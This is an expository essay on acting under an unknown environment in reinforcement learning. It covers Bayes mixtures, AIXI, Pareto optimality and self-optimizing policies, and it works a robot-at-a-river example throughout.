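# Optimizing for a mixture of possible environments when the true one is unknown

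## What does it mean to act well when the environment is unknown?

Decision theory and reinforcement learning both study how to act in an unknown environment. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Often the agent has to choose its actions, or a designer has to train it, before anyone knows which of several possible environments it will face. If the environment is known, the agent can in principle calculate the expected reward of every plan and follow the best one. Marcus Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* contrasts blackjack, where a player can compute the odds, with driving a car in the real world, where this method fails because nobody can compute them.

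One standard response is to weight each possible environment and choose the plan with the best weighted average result. The other is to choose the plan whose worst result in any of them is best. These two approaches can lead to different choices even in very small problems.

A robot, for example, might have to deliver goods across a river. The bridge straight ahead is either sound or broken. A longer road to the other side is safe in either case. The robot can also take time to inspect the bridge before deciding.

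### Histories, policies and environments

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes this set-up for a robot, whose actions are commands to motors and whose observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

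The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the history, possibly at random. An *environment* is a rule that takes any history and the agent's next action and gives the probability of each observation and reward that could follow. Both rules can depend on any part of the history, so an environment may react to something the agent did a thousand steps ago.

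Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a simpler kind of environment. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, what happens next depends only on the latest observation, called the *state*, and the current action. Leike notes that most Atari video games are MDPs if the agent treats the last four frames as a single observation. One frame does not show which way a ball is moving. In a *partially observable* MDP, the next state still depends only on the current state and action, but the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. The robot's problem is partially observable because the condition of the bridge is part of the state and stays hidden until the robot inspects the bridge or crosses it. Every environment is a partially observable MDP if infinitely many states are allowed, because the whole history can serve as the state.

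The *environment class* is the set of environments that the agent or designer treats as possible. The robot's class has two members, sound and broken. Theorists usually take the class to be finite or countable and assume that it contains the true environment, which makes the problem *realizable*. This assumption is weak for a very large class but strong for the robot's. If the bridge is sound but someone has locked a gate across it, neither member describes the true environment. The set-up also places the agent outside its environment, so that the two affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine in the real world, because its computer is part of that world.

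### Value and the effective horizon

The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected reward it earns there. If the agent never stops, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite, so the usual practice is to discount: later rewards count for less. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the commonest form, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each between 0 and 1:

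return = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1. V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π in environment ν, and V⋆(ν) is the highest expected return that any policy reaches in ν.

γ determines how far ahead such an agent looks. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry no more than a small share of the total weight, say 5%. The share remaining after H steps is γ to the power H, so γ = 0.8 gives a horizon of 14 steps and γ = 0.99 gives one of 299. This horizon stays the same as the agent gets older. If the reward at step t instead has weight 1/t², the 5% horizon at step t is roughly 19t steps, according to a formula in Leike's thesis, so an agent that has lived ten times as long looks ten times as far ahead. This matters when an agent is deciding whether to give up reward now to gain information,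 because a longer horizon leaves more time for the information to make up for the lost reward.

Suppose γ = 0.8 in the river example. Once the robot is over a sound bridge, it earns a reward of 1 at every step. If it tries a broken bridge, it falls in and earns 0 forever. The road is slower and yields 0.5 per step. An inspection is always accurate, but it takes one step that earns nothing and delays all later rewards, which reduces their value by a fifth.

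| Policy | Value if the bridge is sound | Value if the bridge is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1.0 | 0 |
| Take the road | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspect, then choose | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Inspect, then take the road regardless | 0.4 | 0.4 |

"Inspect, then choose" means crossing if the bridge turns out sound and taking the road if it turns out broken. The last row is still a policy, but a poor one, since taking the road at once does better in both columns. The other two possible policies are inspecting and then crossing regardless of the result, and inspecting and then crossing only if the bridge is broken. Neither beats "inspect, then choose" in either column.

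With one decision and one optional test, there are only six deterministic policies. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of policies that adapt to what they observe grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so in general one can only approximate the best of them. The table, with a row for every policy and a column for every environment, would be too large to write out for a real robot, but it still describes the problem correctly.

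### Why no policy is best in every column

*Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of what was possible in the environment it actually met:

regret of π in ν = V⋆(ν) − V(π, ν)

If the bridge is intact, a robot that takes the road instead earns 0.5 and has regret 0.5, because crossing would have earned 1.0. Taking the road also earns 0.5 when the bridge is broken, but the regret is then zero because nothing better was available. Regret is a severe standard because it compares the robot with a policy that it could have picked with certainty only by knowing the state of the bridge in advance.

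Ideally, a policy would have zero regret in every environment, but no such policy exists for the environments in the bridge table. The best first action is to cross if the bridge is sound and to take the road if it is broken. The robot's history is empty at the start in both cases, so it must choose its first action the same way in both. Randomizing does not help, because any chance of taking the wrong first action lowers the expected value.

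Kleine Buening and colleagues use a general form of this argument in one of their proofs. If two environments in the class have no optimal policy in common, every policy has positive regret in at least one of them, because a policy with zero regret in both would be optimal in both. Hutter's practical version of the point is that a policy built around a good estimate of the true environment can beat a more general policy in that environment but will probably do worse in others.

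The conflict arises because an agent usually has to give up reward to learn which environment it is in. If inspection didn't reduce reward, the third row of the table would read 1.0 and 0.5, the best entry in each column, and there would be no conflict. In some classes, the agent can identify its environment without losing reward, or one policy suits every member. But Leike observes that exploring gives up immediate rewards and may lead the agent into a trap from which it cannot recover. Trying the bridge, for example, would show whether it is sound, but only by risking such a trap.

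For this reason, "maximize expected reward" does not yet define a problem when the environment is unknown. Kleine Buening and colleagues call it ill-posed. Leike states the general reinforcement learning problem in roughly those words, but says he left it deliberately vague about how to weigh more reward in some environments against less in others. Any definition of acting well has to specify how to make that tradeoff.

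### Priors and the Bayes mixture

One way to settle it is to choose a *prior* before any observation. A prior assigns each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), and the weights sum to one. Hutter interprets each weight as the degree of belief that ν is the true environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a second interpretation, in which a random process draws the environment with these probabilities. If a designer trains the robot on simulated rivers, a third of them with broken bridges, the second interpretation holds in the simulator but may not hold at the real river.

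The *Bayes mixture*, written ξ, is the weighted average of all the environments in the class:

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

For any sequence of actions, the mixture ξ assigns each sequence of observations and rewards the weighted average of the probabilities assigned by the environments in the class. The mixture is itself an environment, as *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) states, so it has values and a best policy like any other.

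With equal weights on sound and broken, ξ is a river where an inspection finds the bridge sound with probability one half, and the bridge then stays as the inspection found it. This is different from a river with a half-strength bridge. Because the bridge's condition stays fixed, a policy that learns can do well in the mixture, which would not be true if a new coin toss decided the condition at every step.

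Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the members:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

In the bridge table, this means multiplying each entry in a row by its column's weight and adding the results. The policy with the highest total is the *mixture-optimal* policy, which much of the literature calls Bayes-optimal. Hutter also proves that the best value in the mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values V⋆(ν). With equal weights on the two bridges, that limit is 0.75, the average of 1.0 and 0.5. Only an agent that knew the state of the bridge beforehand would average that much, and no policy in the table does.

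As the agent gathers experience, the weights shift by Bayes' rule. After a history h, the *posterior weight* of an environment is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × (probability of the observed percepts under ν) ÷ (their probability under ξ)

where a percept is an observation together with its reward, and both probabilities take the agent's actions as given. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and, on its way to the river, hears a creak. A sound bridge creaks with probability 0.2 and a broken one with probability 0.6. The mixture probability of a creak is then 0.4, so the weight on "sound" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the weight on "broken" rises to 0.75. An inspection that never errs would move one of the weights straight to zero. The arithmetic is simple but expensive for a large class: done naively, according to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, each new piece of experience takes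 time at least proportional to the number of environments.

Two features of this rule matter for everything built on it. The first is that the agent's observations count as evidence about the environment, but its own actions don't. If the robot takes the road, the journey is the same in both environments, so the ratio in the formula equals one and the weights don't change. The robot therefore learns nothing about the bridge, however often it takes the road.

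Second, the mixture-optimal policy already accounts for what the agent will learn, so the designer does not need to add a curiosity bonus. The policy is a complete plan, made at the start, of what to do after every possible history. Leike notes that reaching a history does not change what the plan prescribed for it, provided the agent discounts consistently over time. A mixture-optimal robot inspects the bridge exactly when the improvement in its later choice is worth more, on average, than the fifth of the value lost by inspecting.

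### The class of all computable environments

The largest class in common use is infinite and contains, roughly, every environment that a computer program can describe. Hutter considers including all environments but rejects this because one can expect negative results at best from such a general class. Restricting the class to computable environments assumes only that the world has some structure a program could capture. The usual prior over this class favours simpler environments. It gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of its weight. These weights can sum to less than one, and theorists either rescale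 them or work with them as they are. The mixture-optimal agent for this class and prior is called AIXI. Hutter introduced it in 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which lists its main drawback, that no computer can run it exactly. Researchers use it as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average under this prior, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

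### Three rules for choosing a row

The *highest average* rule means fixing a prior and picking the policy with the highest value in the Bayes mixture. *Maximin value* means picking the policy whose lowest value over the class is highest, and *minimax regret* means picking the policy whose largest regret over the class is smallest.

Only averaging needs a prior. The other two rules need only the table, which is much of their appeal to people who distrust priors, but the choice of which environments get a column then matters more. Both rules are older than reinforcement learning. Maximin value is named after the statistician Abraham Wald, and minimax regret goes back to Leonard Savage, also a statistician. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares such criteria axiom by axiom.

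All three rules exclude the bottom row of the bridge table. But if the robot starts out confident enough that the bridge is sound, and it must choose a single row rather than randomize, each rule selects a different row.

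## What does maximizing the average over environments guarantee?

The averaging robot's choice at the river depends on w, the prior weight it gives to a sound bridge. Crossing has an average reward of w, since the reward is 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 otherwise. Taking the road has a reward of 0.5 whatever w is. Inspecting and then choosing has an average reward of 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w. The road is therefore best when w is below 1/4, inspecting is best when w is between 1/4 and 2/3, and crossing is best when w is above 2/3.

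| Weight on "sound" | Cross | Take the road | Inspect, then choose | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Road |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Road and inspection tie |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Inspection |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Inspection and crossing tie |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Crossing |

By definition, the mixture-optimal policy has the highest average value under the robot's prior. This doesn't make clear how well the policy does at one particular river, where the bridge is either sound or broken. Hutter proved guarantees that compare the policy with other policies in each environment separately. They all rest on the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments.

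### Linear values and a convex optimum

A policy's value in an environment is a sum over all possible histories. Each term is the return of a history multiplied by the probability that the policy picks its actions and the probability that the environment responds with its percepts. The policy's action probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same in every environment, and the environment affects only the last factor. In the mixture, that factor is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, and reordering the sums gives the weighted average of the policy's values in the member environments. In this sense, value is *linear* in the environment. For an agent that never stops, the same argument applies to the first m steps, and discounting makes the remaining steps negligible as m grows.

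The best achievable value V⋆ is not linear, because the best policy changes from one environment to another. Writing π_ξ for the mixture-optimal policy, Hutter gets an inequality instead:

V⋆(ξ) = V(π_ξ, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π_ξ, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) V⋆(ν)

The first equality holds by the definition of π_ξ and the second by linearity. The inequality holds because π_ξ cannot earn more in any environment than the best policy for that environment. A function with this property is *convex*.

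The inequality means that uncertainty about the environment never raises the best achievable average. With equal weights on the two bridges, the robot's best average is 0.6, which is 0.15 less than the 0.75 it could average with advance knowledge. This shortfall is the average regret of the mixture-optimal policy. No policy has a lower average regret, because the 0.75 does not depend on what the robot does. Maximizing average value under a fixed prior is therefore the same problem as minimizing average regret. The inequality applies only to averages, so the best average can exceed the best value in a particular environment, as 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 that even a fully informed robot would get at a broken bridge.

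Convexity also implies that free information cannot lower the best average, though it may not raise it. In the earlier example, a creak moved the robot's weight on "sound" from 0.5 to 0.25. By the same arithmetic, silence would move it to 2/3. Inspection ties with another policy at exactly these two weights, so it remains a best choice whether or not the bridge creaks. Listening for creaks therefore does not raise the best average for a robot that starts at 0.5. Information raises it only if it could lead the robot to a better choice than the one it would have made anyway.

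### Why no policy dominates the averaging policy

One policy *dominates* another if it earns at least as much in every environment in the class and more in at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Hutter's proof that mixture-optimal policies have this property is short. Suppose some policy π dominated π_ξ. Then

V(π, ν) ≥ V(π_ξ, ν) for every ν, with strict inequality for at least one ν

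If we multiply each inequality by w(ν) and add the results, then by linearity the totals are the values of the two policies in the mixture, so V(π, ξ) > V(π_ξ, ξ). But π_ξ has the highest value in the mixture by definition, so no such π exists.

The proof needs positive weights to get the strict inequality. If the environment where π does better had weight zero, π's advantage there would add nothing to the weighted sum. It would then follow only that π does at least as well as π_ξ in the mixture, which doesn't contradict the optimality of π_ξ because the two could tie.

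For example, suppose that inspecting the bridge did not reduce the reward and that the robot were certain the bridge is broken. Inspecting and then taking the road regardless would earn 0.5, the most any policy can earn at a broken bridge. "Inspect, then choose" would also earn 0.5 there, but it would earn 1.0 at a sound bridge, where the other policy still earns 0.5. Both policies would therefore maximize the average under the robot's prior, even though "inspect, then choose" dominates the other.

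Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even when some weights are zero, there is still no other policy that does strictly better than the maximizing policy in every environment. If the best policy under the prior is unique, it is Pareto-optimal even with zero weights, because any policy that dominated it would have to at least tie for best. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) note this result for statistical decisions in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*.

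Hutter's theorem puts no condition on what the environments are like, so they may contain traps or have nothing in common. The theorem also holds partway through the agent's life, with posterior weights in place of the prior. But once an inspection has shown that the bridge is sound, the "broken" environment has weight zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how the robot would perform in it.

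Hutter treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but different policies can satisfy it. In the bridge table, crossing, taking the road, and inspecting before choosing are all Pareto-optimal. Inspecting and then taking the road regardless of the result is not, because taking the road immediately dominates it.

### The price of a gain elsewhere

A policy can be Pareto-optimal and still be a bad bargain, for instance if it passes up large gains in many environments to avoid a tiny loss in one. Hutter proves a stronger property that limits such bargains, *balanced Pareto optimality*. For any other policy π,

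Σ w(ν) [V(π_ξ, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0

By linearity, the left side is the difference between the two policies' values in the mixture, and π_ξ has the highest value there. So if an agent switches away from π_ξ, its weighted losses are at least as large as its weighted gains. When it loses value in only one environment λ, its gain in any other environment η has a simple limit:

gain in η ≤ (w(λ) ÷ w(η)) × loss in λ

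At w = 0.8, the averaging robot crosses. If it inspected instead, it would lose 0.2 at a sound bridge and gain 0.4 at a broken one. The theorem limits the gain to the loss times the ratio of the weights, which is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. At w = 2/3, the ratio is 2 and the limit is 0.4, so crossing and inspecting tie. At any lower weight, the gain would exceed the limit, so crossing is not mixture-optimal.

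This protection is weak for environments with little weight. Under AIXI's prior, for example, if one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, switching to a different policy can gain up to 1,024 times as much value in the complex environment as it loses in the simple one. The theorem therefore does not exclude a policy that gives up a thousandth of the available value in the simple environment and gains all of it in the complex one. The protection is strict in the other direction, because a policy that loses value in the complex environment can gain at most about a thousandth as much in the simple one.

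Balanced Pareto optimality is mixture optimality written out environment by environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also equates it with maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence, which averages an agent's value over all computable environments. Both therefore depend on the chosen prior.

These guarantees apply to the exact mixture-optimal policy, which can be very hard to find. According to Grand-Clément, the problem is NP-hard even for two equally weighted MDPs with different transition probabilities, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is much easier if the MDPs differ only in their rewards, because the designer can average the rewards and solve one ordinary MDP.

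An approximate solution keeps part of the guarantee. If a policy's value in the mixture is within ε of the best, another policy may dominate it, but by linearity that policy's advantage in environment η is at most ε ÷ w(η). With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 0.2 on "broken", the advantage at a broken bridge is at most 0.05.

### Does every Pareto-optimal policy maximize some average?

If every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the average under some prior, anyone who chooses such a policy acts as though they had a prior and averaged over it, even if they never thought about priors. Wald proved the first results of this kind for statistical decisions. Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no other rule dominates it, and a set of rules a *complete class* if every rule outside the set is dominated by one inside it. With finitely many possible states of the world and finite losses, every admissible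 rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior (summarized in Duanmu and Roy, 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*).

Grand-Clément proves the counterpart for policies in a finite set of MDPs. In the geometric proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its values in the different environments. In the bridge example, crossing is the point (1, 0), inspecting before choosing is (0.8, 0.4), and the road is (0.5, 0.5). If the robot may randomize between two policies, it can also reach every point on the line between them, so the set of reachable points is convex.

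The points that are better than a given Pareto-optimal point in every coordinate form a second convex set, which does not overlap the first. By a standard theorem, a flat boundary separates the two sets, and with two environments this boundary is a line. Its slope gives the weights. None of them can be negative, because otherwise points far enough out in the better region would fall on the wrong side. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights form a prior under which the policy at the given point has the highest average.

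For the robot, the upper-right edge of the set runs from the road to inspection and then to crossing. The slopes of these two segments correspond to w = 1/4 and w = 2/3, the same thresholds as before. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the road and inspection earns an average of 0.65 if the bridge is sound and 0.45 if it is broken. This strategy is Pareto-optimal, but it maximizes the average over environments only at w = 1/4. Tossing the coin between the road and crossing earns 0.75 and 0.25. Inspection earns more in both cases, so this second strategy doesn't maximize the average under any prior with positive weights.

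Some of the resulting weights may be zero when the set of points has a curved edge. For example, the tangent line at the top of a circle is horizontal, which puts all the weight on the vertical coordinate. If the set has finitely many corners, as it does for the robot, Grand-Clément shows that strictly positive weights always exist.

The converse also depends on randomization. Suppose the inspection took two steps instead of one, so that inspecting before choosing was worth 0.64 if the bridge is sound and 0.32 if it is broken. Neither crossing nor taking the road dominates inspecting, yet inspecting isn't best at any w. At w = 0.5, it averages 0.48, while the other two average 0.5. If the robot may randomize, inspecting is dominated, because crossing with probability 0.3 and otherwise taking the road earns 0.65 if the bridge is sound and 0.35 if it is broken.

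*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same pattern holds for an agent with several reward functions in one environment. Maximizing averages of the rewards with positive weights finds exactly the Pareto-optimal policies if policies may randomize, but it can miss some if they must be deterministic.

Whether the geometric argument applies also depends on the agent's memory. In a simplified account of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent has two buttons. In one environment only the first button gives a reward, worth 1. In the other only the second does, and its reward is worth 4. Pressing the wrong button just uses up a step, which halves the value of whatever comes later. An agent without memory that presses either button with probability one half at every step has values of 2/3 and 8/3. An agent with memory can switch buttons after a failure.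 If it starts with the first button a third of the time, it gets the same 2/3 in the first environment but 10/3 in the second. An agent without memory cannot choose a strategy at random once and then stick to it, so the points it can reach form a curve without the straight lines between them. That set isn't convex, so the geometric argument does not apply to it.

### What changes in infinite classes

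With infinitely many environments, a policy can be Pareto-optimal without maximizing the average under any prior. The textbook example from statistics is guessing the mean of a normal distribution with known spread from a single draw, with squared error as the loss. The obvious guess is the observed number. Duanmu and Roy recount that this rule is admissible (the statistical term for Pareto-optimal) but isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. If the distribution has standard deviation 1 and the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation k, the Bayes-optimal guess is k² ÷ (k² + 1) times the observation. This factor approaches 1 as the prior gets wider, but never reaches it. A prior spread evenly over the whole number line would give exactly 1, but its total weight would be infinite.

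Repairing the converse by also accepting limits of Bayes-optimal rules would include some dominated rules. When estimating three or more means at once, guessing the observed values is still a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, but the statistician Charles Stein showed that another rule dominates it.

Duanmu and colleagues restore an exact match by allowing infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the available rules include all their randomized combinations, a rule is admissible exactly when some such prior gives every state positive weight and makes the rule at least as good on average as every other ordinary rule. This is a satisfying answer in theory, but a computer can't store such a prior as a list of ordinary numbers.

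The guarantee for the averaging agent extends more easily to infinite classes. Hutter's proof covers countably infinite ones. In a continuous class, such as one with a separate environment for every possible strength of the bridge, a prior may give no weight to any single environment, so a policy can do better in one environment without raising the average. Duanmu and Roy describe the usual remedy, which is to assume that a policy's value changes continuously with the environment. A policy that does better at one bridge strength then also does better at nearby strengths, and together these have positive weight if the prior covers the whole range.

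### Every policy is Pareto-optimal in a large enough class

Adding environments to the class makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, because the dominating policy can't do worse in any of them. Leike and Hutter show that the class of all computable environments is so large that no policy dominates any other. Every policy is therefore Pareto-optimal in that class, including AIXI and an agent that always takes the same action.

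Their proof takes an arbitrary policy π and supposes that some policy π′ dominates it. Since π′ earns more than π in at least one environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. Let k be the first step at which they do. Leike and Hutter then construct a "buddy environment" for π. For the first k − 1 steps, it returns the percepts of that shared history, whatever the agent does. From step k on, every reward is 1 if the agent's action at step k is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise.

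Both policies collect the same rewards before step k. From step k on, π gets all the remaining reward and π′ gets none. With the discounting used for the robot, the difference in value is γᵏ⁻¹, which is positive. So π′ does worse than π in the buddy environment and therefore doesn't dominate π.

The buddy environment belongs to the class because it is computable, even if π is not. A program for it needs only a finite list of percepts and one action. The same idea works for randomized policies if the environment rewards an action that π takes with higher probability than π′.

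Two buddy environments are enough to rescue the poor policy in the bridge example, "inspect, then take the road regardless". In the first, a robot that begins by inspecting earns 1 at every step, and any other robot earns 0 forever. In the second, the robot earns nothing at the first step and sees a sound bridge. After that, it earns 1 at every step if it takes the road and 0 forever if it does anything else.

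The poor policy is worth 1.0 in the first of these environments and 0.8 in the second. To match it in both, a policy must always inspect first and always take the road after finding the bridge sound. Such a policy can earn at most 0.4 in each of the original two environments, which is what the poor policy earns there.

These environments are contrived but simple. Leike and Hutter point out that a buddy environment is a partially observable MDP with finitely many states. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal even in the class of all such problems, which is much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

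Maximizing the average can still rule out the poor policy. If each of the two buddies has weight 0.001 and the original environments share the rest equally, the poor policy averages about 0.40 and "inspect, then choose" about 0.60. With the buddies included, the poor policy is no longer dominated, however small their weights are, but such small weights barely change the average. In such a large class, the prior is therefore the only basis for rejecting the poor policy.

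In a small class, the designer can sometimes reject a policy without choosing a prior. The original bridge class has two members, and in both of them an inspection takes a step that earns nothing. A designer who is sure of this can discard "inspect, then take the road regardless" without deciding how likely the bridge is to be sound. If the designer also has to allow for environments where an inspection earns reward even when its result is ignored, dominance may no longer be enough to reject the policy, and the designer then has to say how likely those environments are.

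## When does the averaging agent end up doing as well as if it had known the environment?

A robot that gives a weight of 0.8 to the bridge being sound maximizes its average reward by crossing at once. If the bridge is broken, the robot gets no reward from then on. Pareto optimality allows this. But crossing without inspecting the bridge is only attractive if inspection gives up a large share of the possible reward, and that share depends on how long the robot has to act.

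Suppose the robot acts for m steps, does not discount, and maximizes its average reward per step. Crossing is still worth w, the weight on "sound". Inspecting now takes one of the m steps, so inspecting and then choosing is worth (1 − 1/m)(0.5 + 0.5w). Crossing is better only if w is above (m − 1) ÷ (m + 1), which is about 0.82 when m is 10 and 0.998 when m is 1,000. Unless the robot starts out certain, it will inspect if m is large enough. Its average reward then falls short of a fully informed robot's by at most 1/m.

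The averaging agent does not always catch up with an agent that knows the true environment, but Hutter proved that it does in every class of environments where some policy can.

### Two definitions of catching up

Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class. He defines this in two ways. The *average-reward* version requires the gap between the policy's expected reward per step and the best achievable in that environment to shrink to zero as the lifespan m grows. The agent may use a different policy for each lifespan, since a policy that works well over a hundred steps may be a poor way to start a lifespan of a million.

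The *future-value* version is for an agent that discounts rewards and never stops. The future value at step k is the discounted reward still to come, divided by the total discount weight of the remaining steps. Without this division, every policy's future value would go to zero because the weights do. A policy is self-optimizing if, with probability one, its future value approaches the best future value available from the same history.

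This version compares policies from the same history, so it doesn't count losses from earlier mistakes. A robot that has fallen into the river earns 0 forever, but its future regret is zero because no policy could earn more from there. In the bridge example, every policy passes this test from the third step on, because no choices remain by then. The average-reward version counts from the first step, so a robot that falls in has a shortfall of 0.5 no matter how long it runs.

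### The value-difference lemma

Both of Hutter's theorems rest on a short inequality. Let μ be the true environment, π any rival policy, and D the rival's weighted average regret:

D = Σ w(ν) [V⋆(ν) − V(π, ν)]

The lemma states that the mixture-optimal policy π_ξ has regret of at most D ÷ w(μ) in the true environment. The proof starts from that regret, multiplied by its weight:

w(μ) [V⋆(μ) − V(π_ξ, μ)]

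≤ Σ w(ν) [V⋆(ν) − V(π_ξ, ν)]

≤ Σ w(ν) [V⋆(ν) − V(π, ν)] = D

The first inequality holds because the sum adds the weighted regrets in all the other environments, and no regret is negative. The second holds because π_ξ has the lowest average regret of any policy. Dividing by w(μ) gives the lemma.

In the discounted bridge example with equal weights, the mixture-optimal policy is to inspect and then choose. Taking the road has regret 0.5 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it is broken, so D is 0.25, and the lemma limits the regret of inspecting to 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 in either case. The actual regret is 0.2 if the bridge is sound and 0.1 if it is broken. The bound is loose partly because taking the road is a poor policy to compare against, and partly because the lemma covers the case where all the average regret comes from the true environment.

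The lemma is useful because any policy can serve as the comparison. A mathematician can pick a crude one that is easy to analyse, work out its regret in each environment, and get a guarantee for the mixture-optimal policy without computing that policy.

### If any policy succeeds, so does the averaging policy

Suppose that for each lifespan m some rival has an average regret per step of at most d(m) in every environment of the class. Then D is also at most d(m), and by the lemma, the averaging agent's regret per step is at most d(m) ÷ w(μ). Because the weight w(μ) is positive and does not depend on m, the averaging agent's regret per step goes to zero if d(m) does as m grows. The bound is much larger than d(m) if the prior gave the true environment little weight.

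An infinite class needs a further argument, because the rival may take longer and longer to succeed down the list of environments, with no common d(m). Hutter chooses a finite group of environments that carries all but a small share ε of the prior weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the environments outside the group add at most ε to D, however badly the rival does in them. Because the group is finite, there is a lifespan beyond which the rival's regret is below ε in every environment inside it. Beyond that lifespan, D is at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, D goes to zero, but the argument doesn't show how fast.

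Hutter's theorem requires only that the class admits some self-optimizing policy. This condition is both necessary and sufficient. The environments need not be Markov, and they may contain traps, as those in the bridge class do. The bridge class satisfies the condition because the robot can test for the trap without entering it.

### A first choice that cannot be taken back

Without the inspection, the bridge class no longer satisfies the condition. A robot that crosses with probability p and otherwise takes the road has regret 0.5(1 − p) if the bridge is sound and 0.5p if it is broken. These add to 0.5 for every lifespan, so at least one is always 0.25 or more.

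The failure is starker in a class where the first action, going left or right, determines all later rewards. In one environment, left leads to a reward of 1 at every step and right leads to 0, and in the other environment it is the reverse. An agent that knows which environment it is in averages 1 in either. An agent that goes left with probability p averages p in the first and 1 − p in the second. Its regrets are therefore 1 − p and p, which add up to 1, so its regret is at least one half in one of the environments.

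No policy is self-optimizing in the average-reward sense for this forced-choice class, however long the agent runs. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by making the choice for which it needs that knowledge. An averaging agent with a weight of 0.51 on the first environment goes left. If it is in the second environment, it then earns nothing forever, even though its policy is Pareto-optimal and maximizes the average under its prior.

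### Environments where mistakes can be undone

The best-known classes that satisfy the condition consist of Markov decision processes (MDPs) in which an agent can always recover. Hutter calls an MDP *ergodic* if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Leike uses the word only for MDPs in which every policy keeps reaching every state. He calls an MDP *weakly communicating* if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in finite expected time, which is close to Hutter's definition of ergodic. An environment in which a robot can get permanently stuck at the bottom of a river is not ergodic in either sense.

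For these MDPs, Hutter sketches a deliberately simple rival:

1. Act at random for the first k steps.
2. Estimate the probability of each transition between states from how often it occurred.
3. For the rest of the lifespan, follow the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

Random actions eventually reach every state, so the number of observations of each transition grows in proportion to k. The estimates are frequencies, so their error is of order 1/√k. Hutter states that this leads to a loss of the same order in average reward. The agent also loses at most a fraction k/m of the total reward during the random phase. A longer random phase improves the estimates but leaves the agent less time to use them. The two losses are equal when k is about m^(2/3), and both are then of order m^(−1/3).

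With a lifespan of a million steps, the rival explores for 10,000. If the constant in front of m^(−1/3) is 1, its shortfall is 0.01 per step. For a class of ten equally weighted environments, the averaging agent's shortfall is, by the lemma, at most ten times that, or 0.1. With a lifespan of a billion steps, this limit falls to 0.01. In the million-step case, the averaging agent's average shortfall over all ten environments cannot exceed the rival's 0.01, so its shortfall could reach 0.1 in one environment only if it were zero in the other nine.

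However, a constant of 1 is optimistic. Hutter's argument uses a lower bound on the chance that random actions reach a given state in time. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of one half, that bound is one in 262,144. Real problems are usually easier than this worst case, and Hutter did not try to find a good rival. Still, the theorem is about the very long run. Leike makes a similar point about multi-armed bandits, which are MDPs with a single state. He writes that it is very easy to find policies that are close to optimal in the limit, and that research concentrates on the constants because they determine how well an algorithm works in practice.

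The m^(−1/3) convergence rate applies to finite classes, though convergence also holds for countable classes, such as all ergodic MDPs with rational transition probabilities. This class contains arbitrarily close approximations to every ergodic MDP. Hutter wrote in 2002 that most of the results carry over to continuous classes under mild conditions, but *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) still lists a self-optimization theorem for continuous mixtures as future work.

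That paper extends the ergodic result to environments where the next percept depends on the last n steps, not just the latest one. The proof treats those n steps as a single state, which turns the environment into an ordinary MDP. The result gives theoretical support to the paper's practical agent, which approximates AIXI by learning a mixture of such environments and planning with random simulations.

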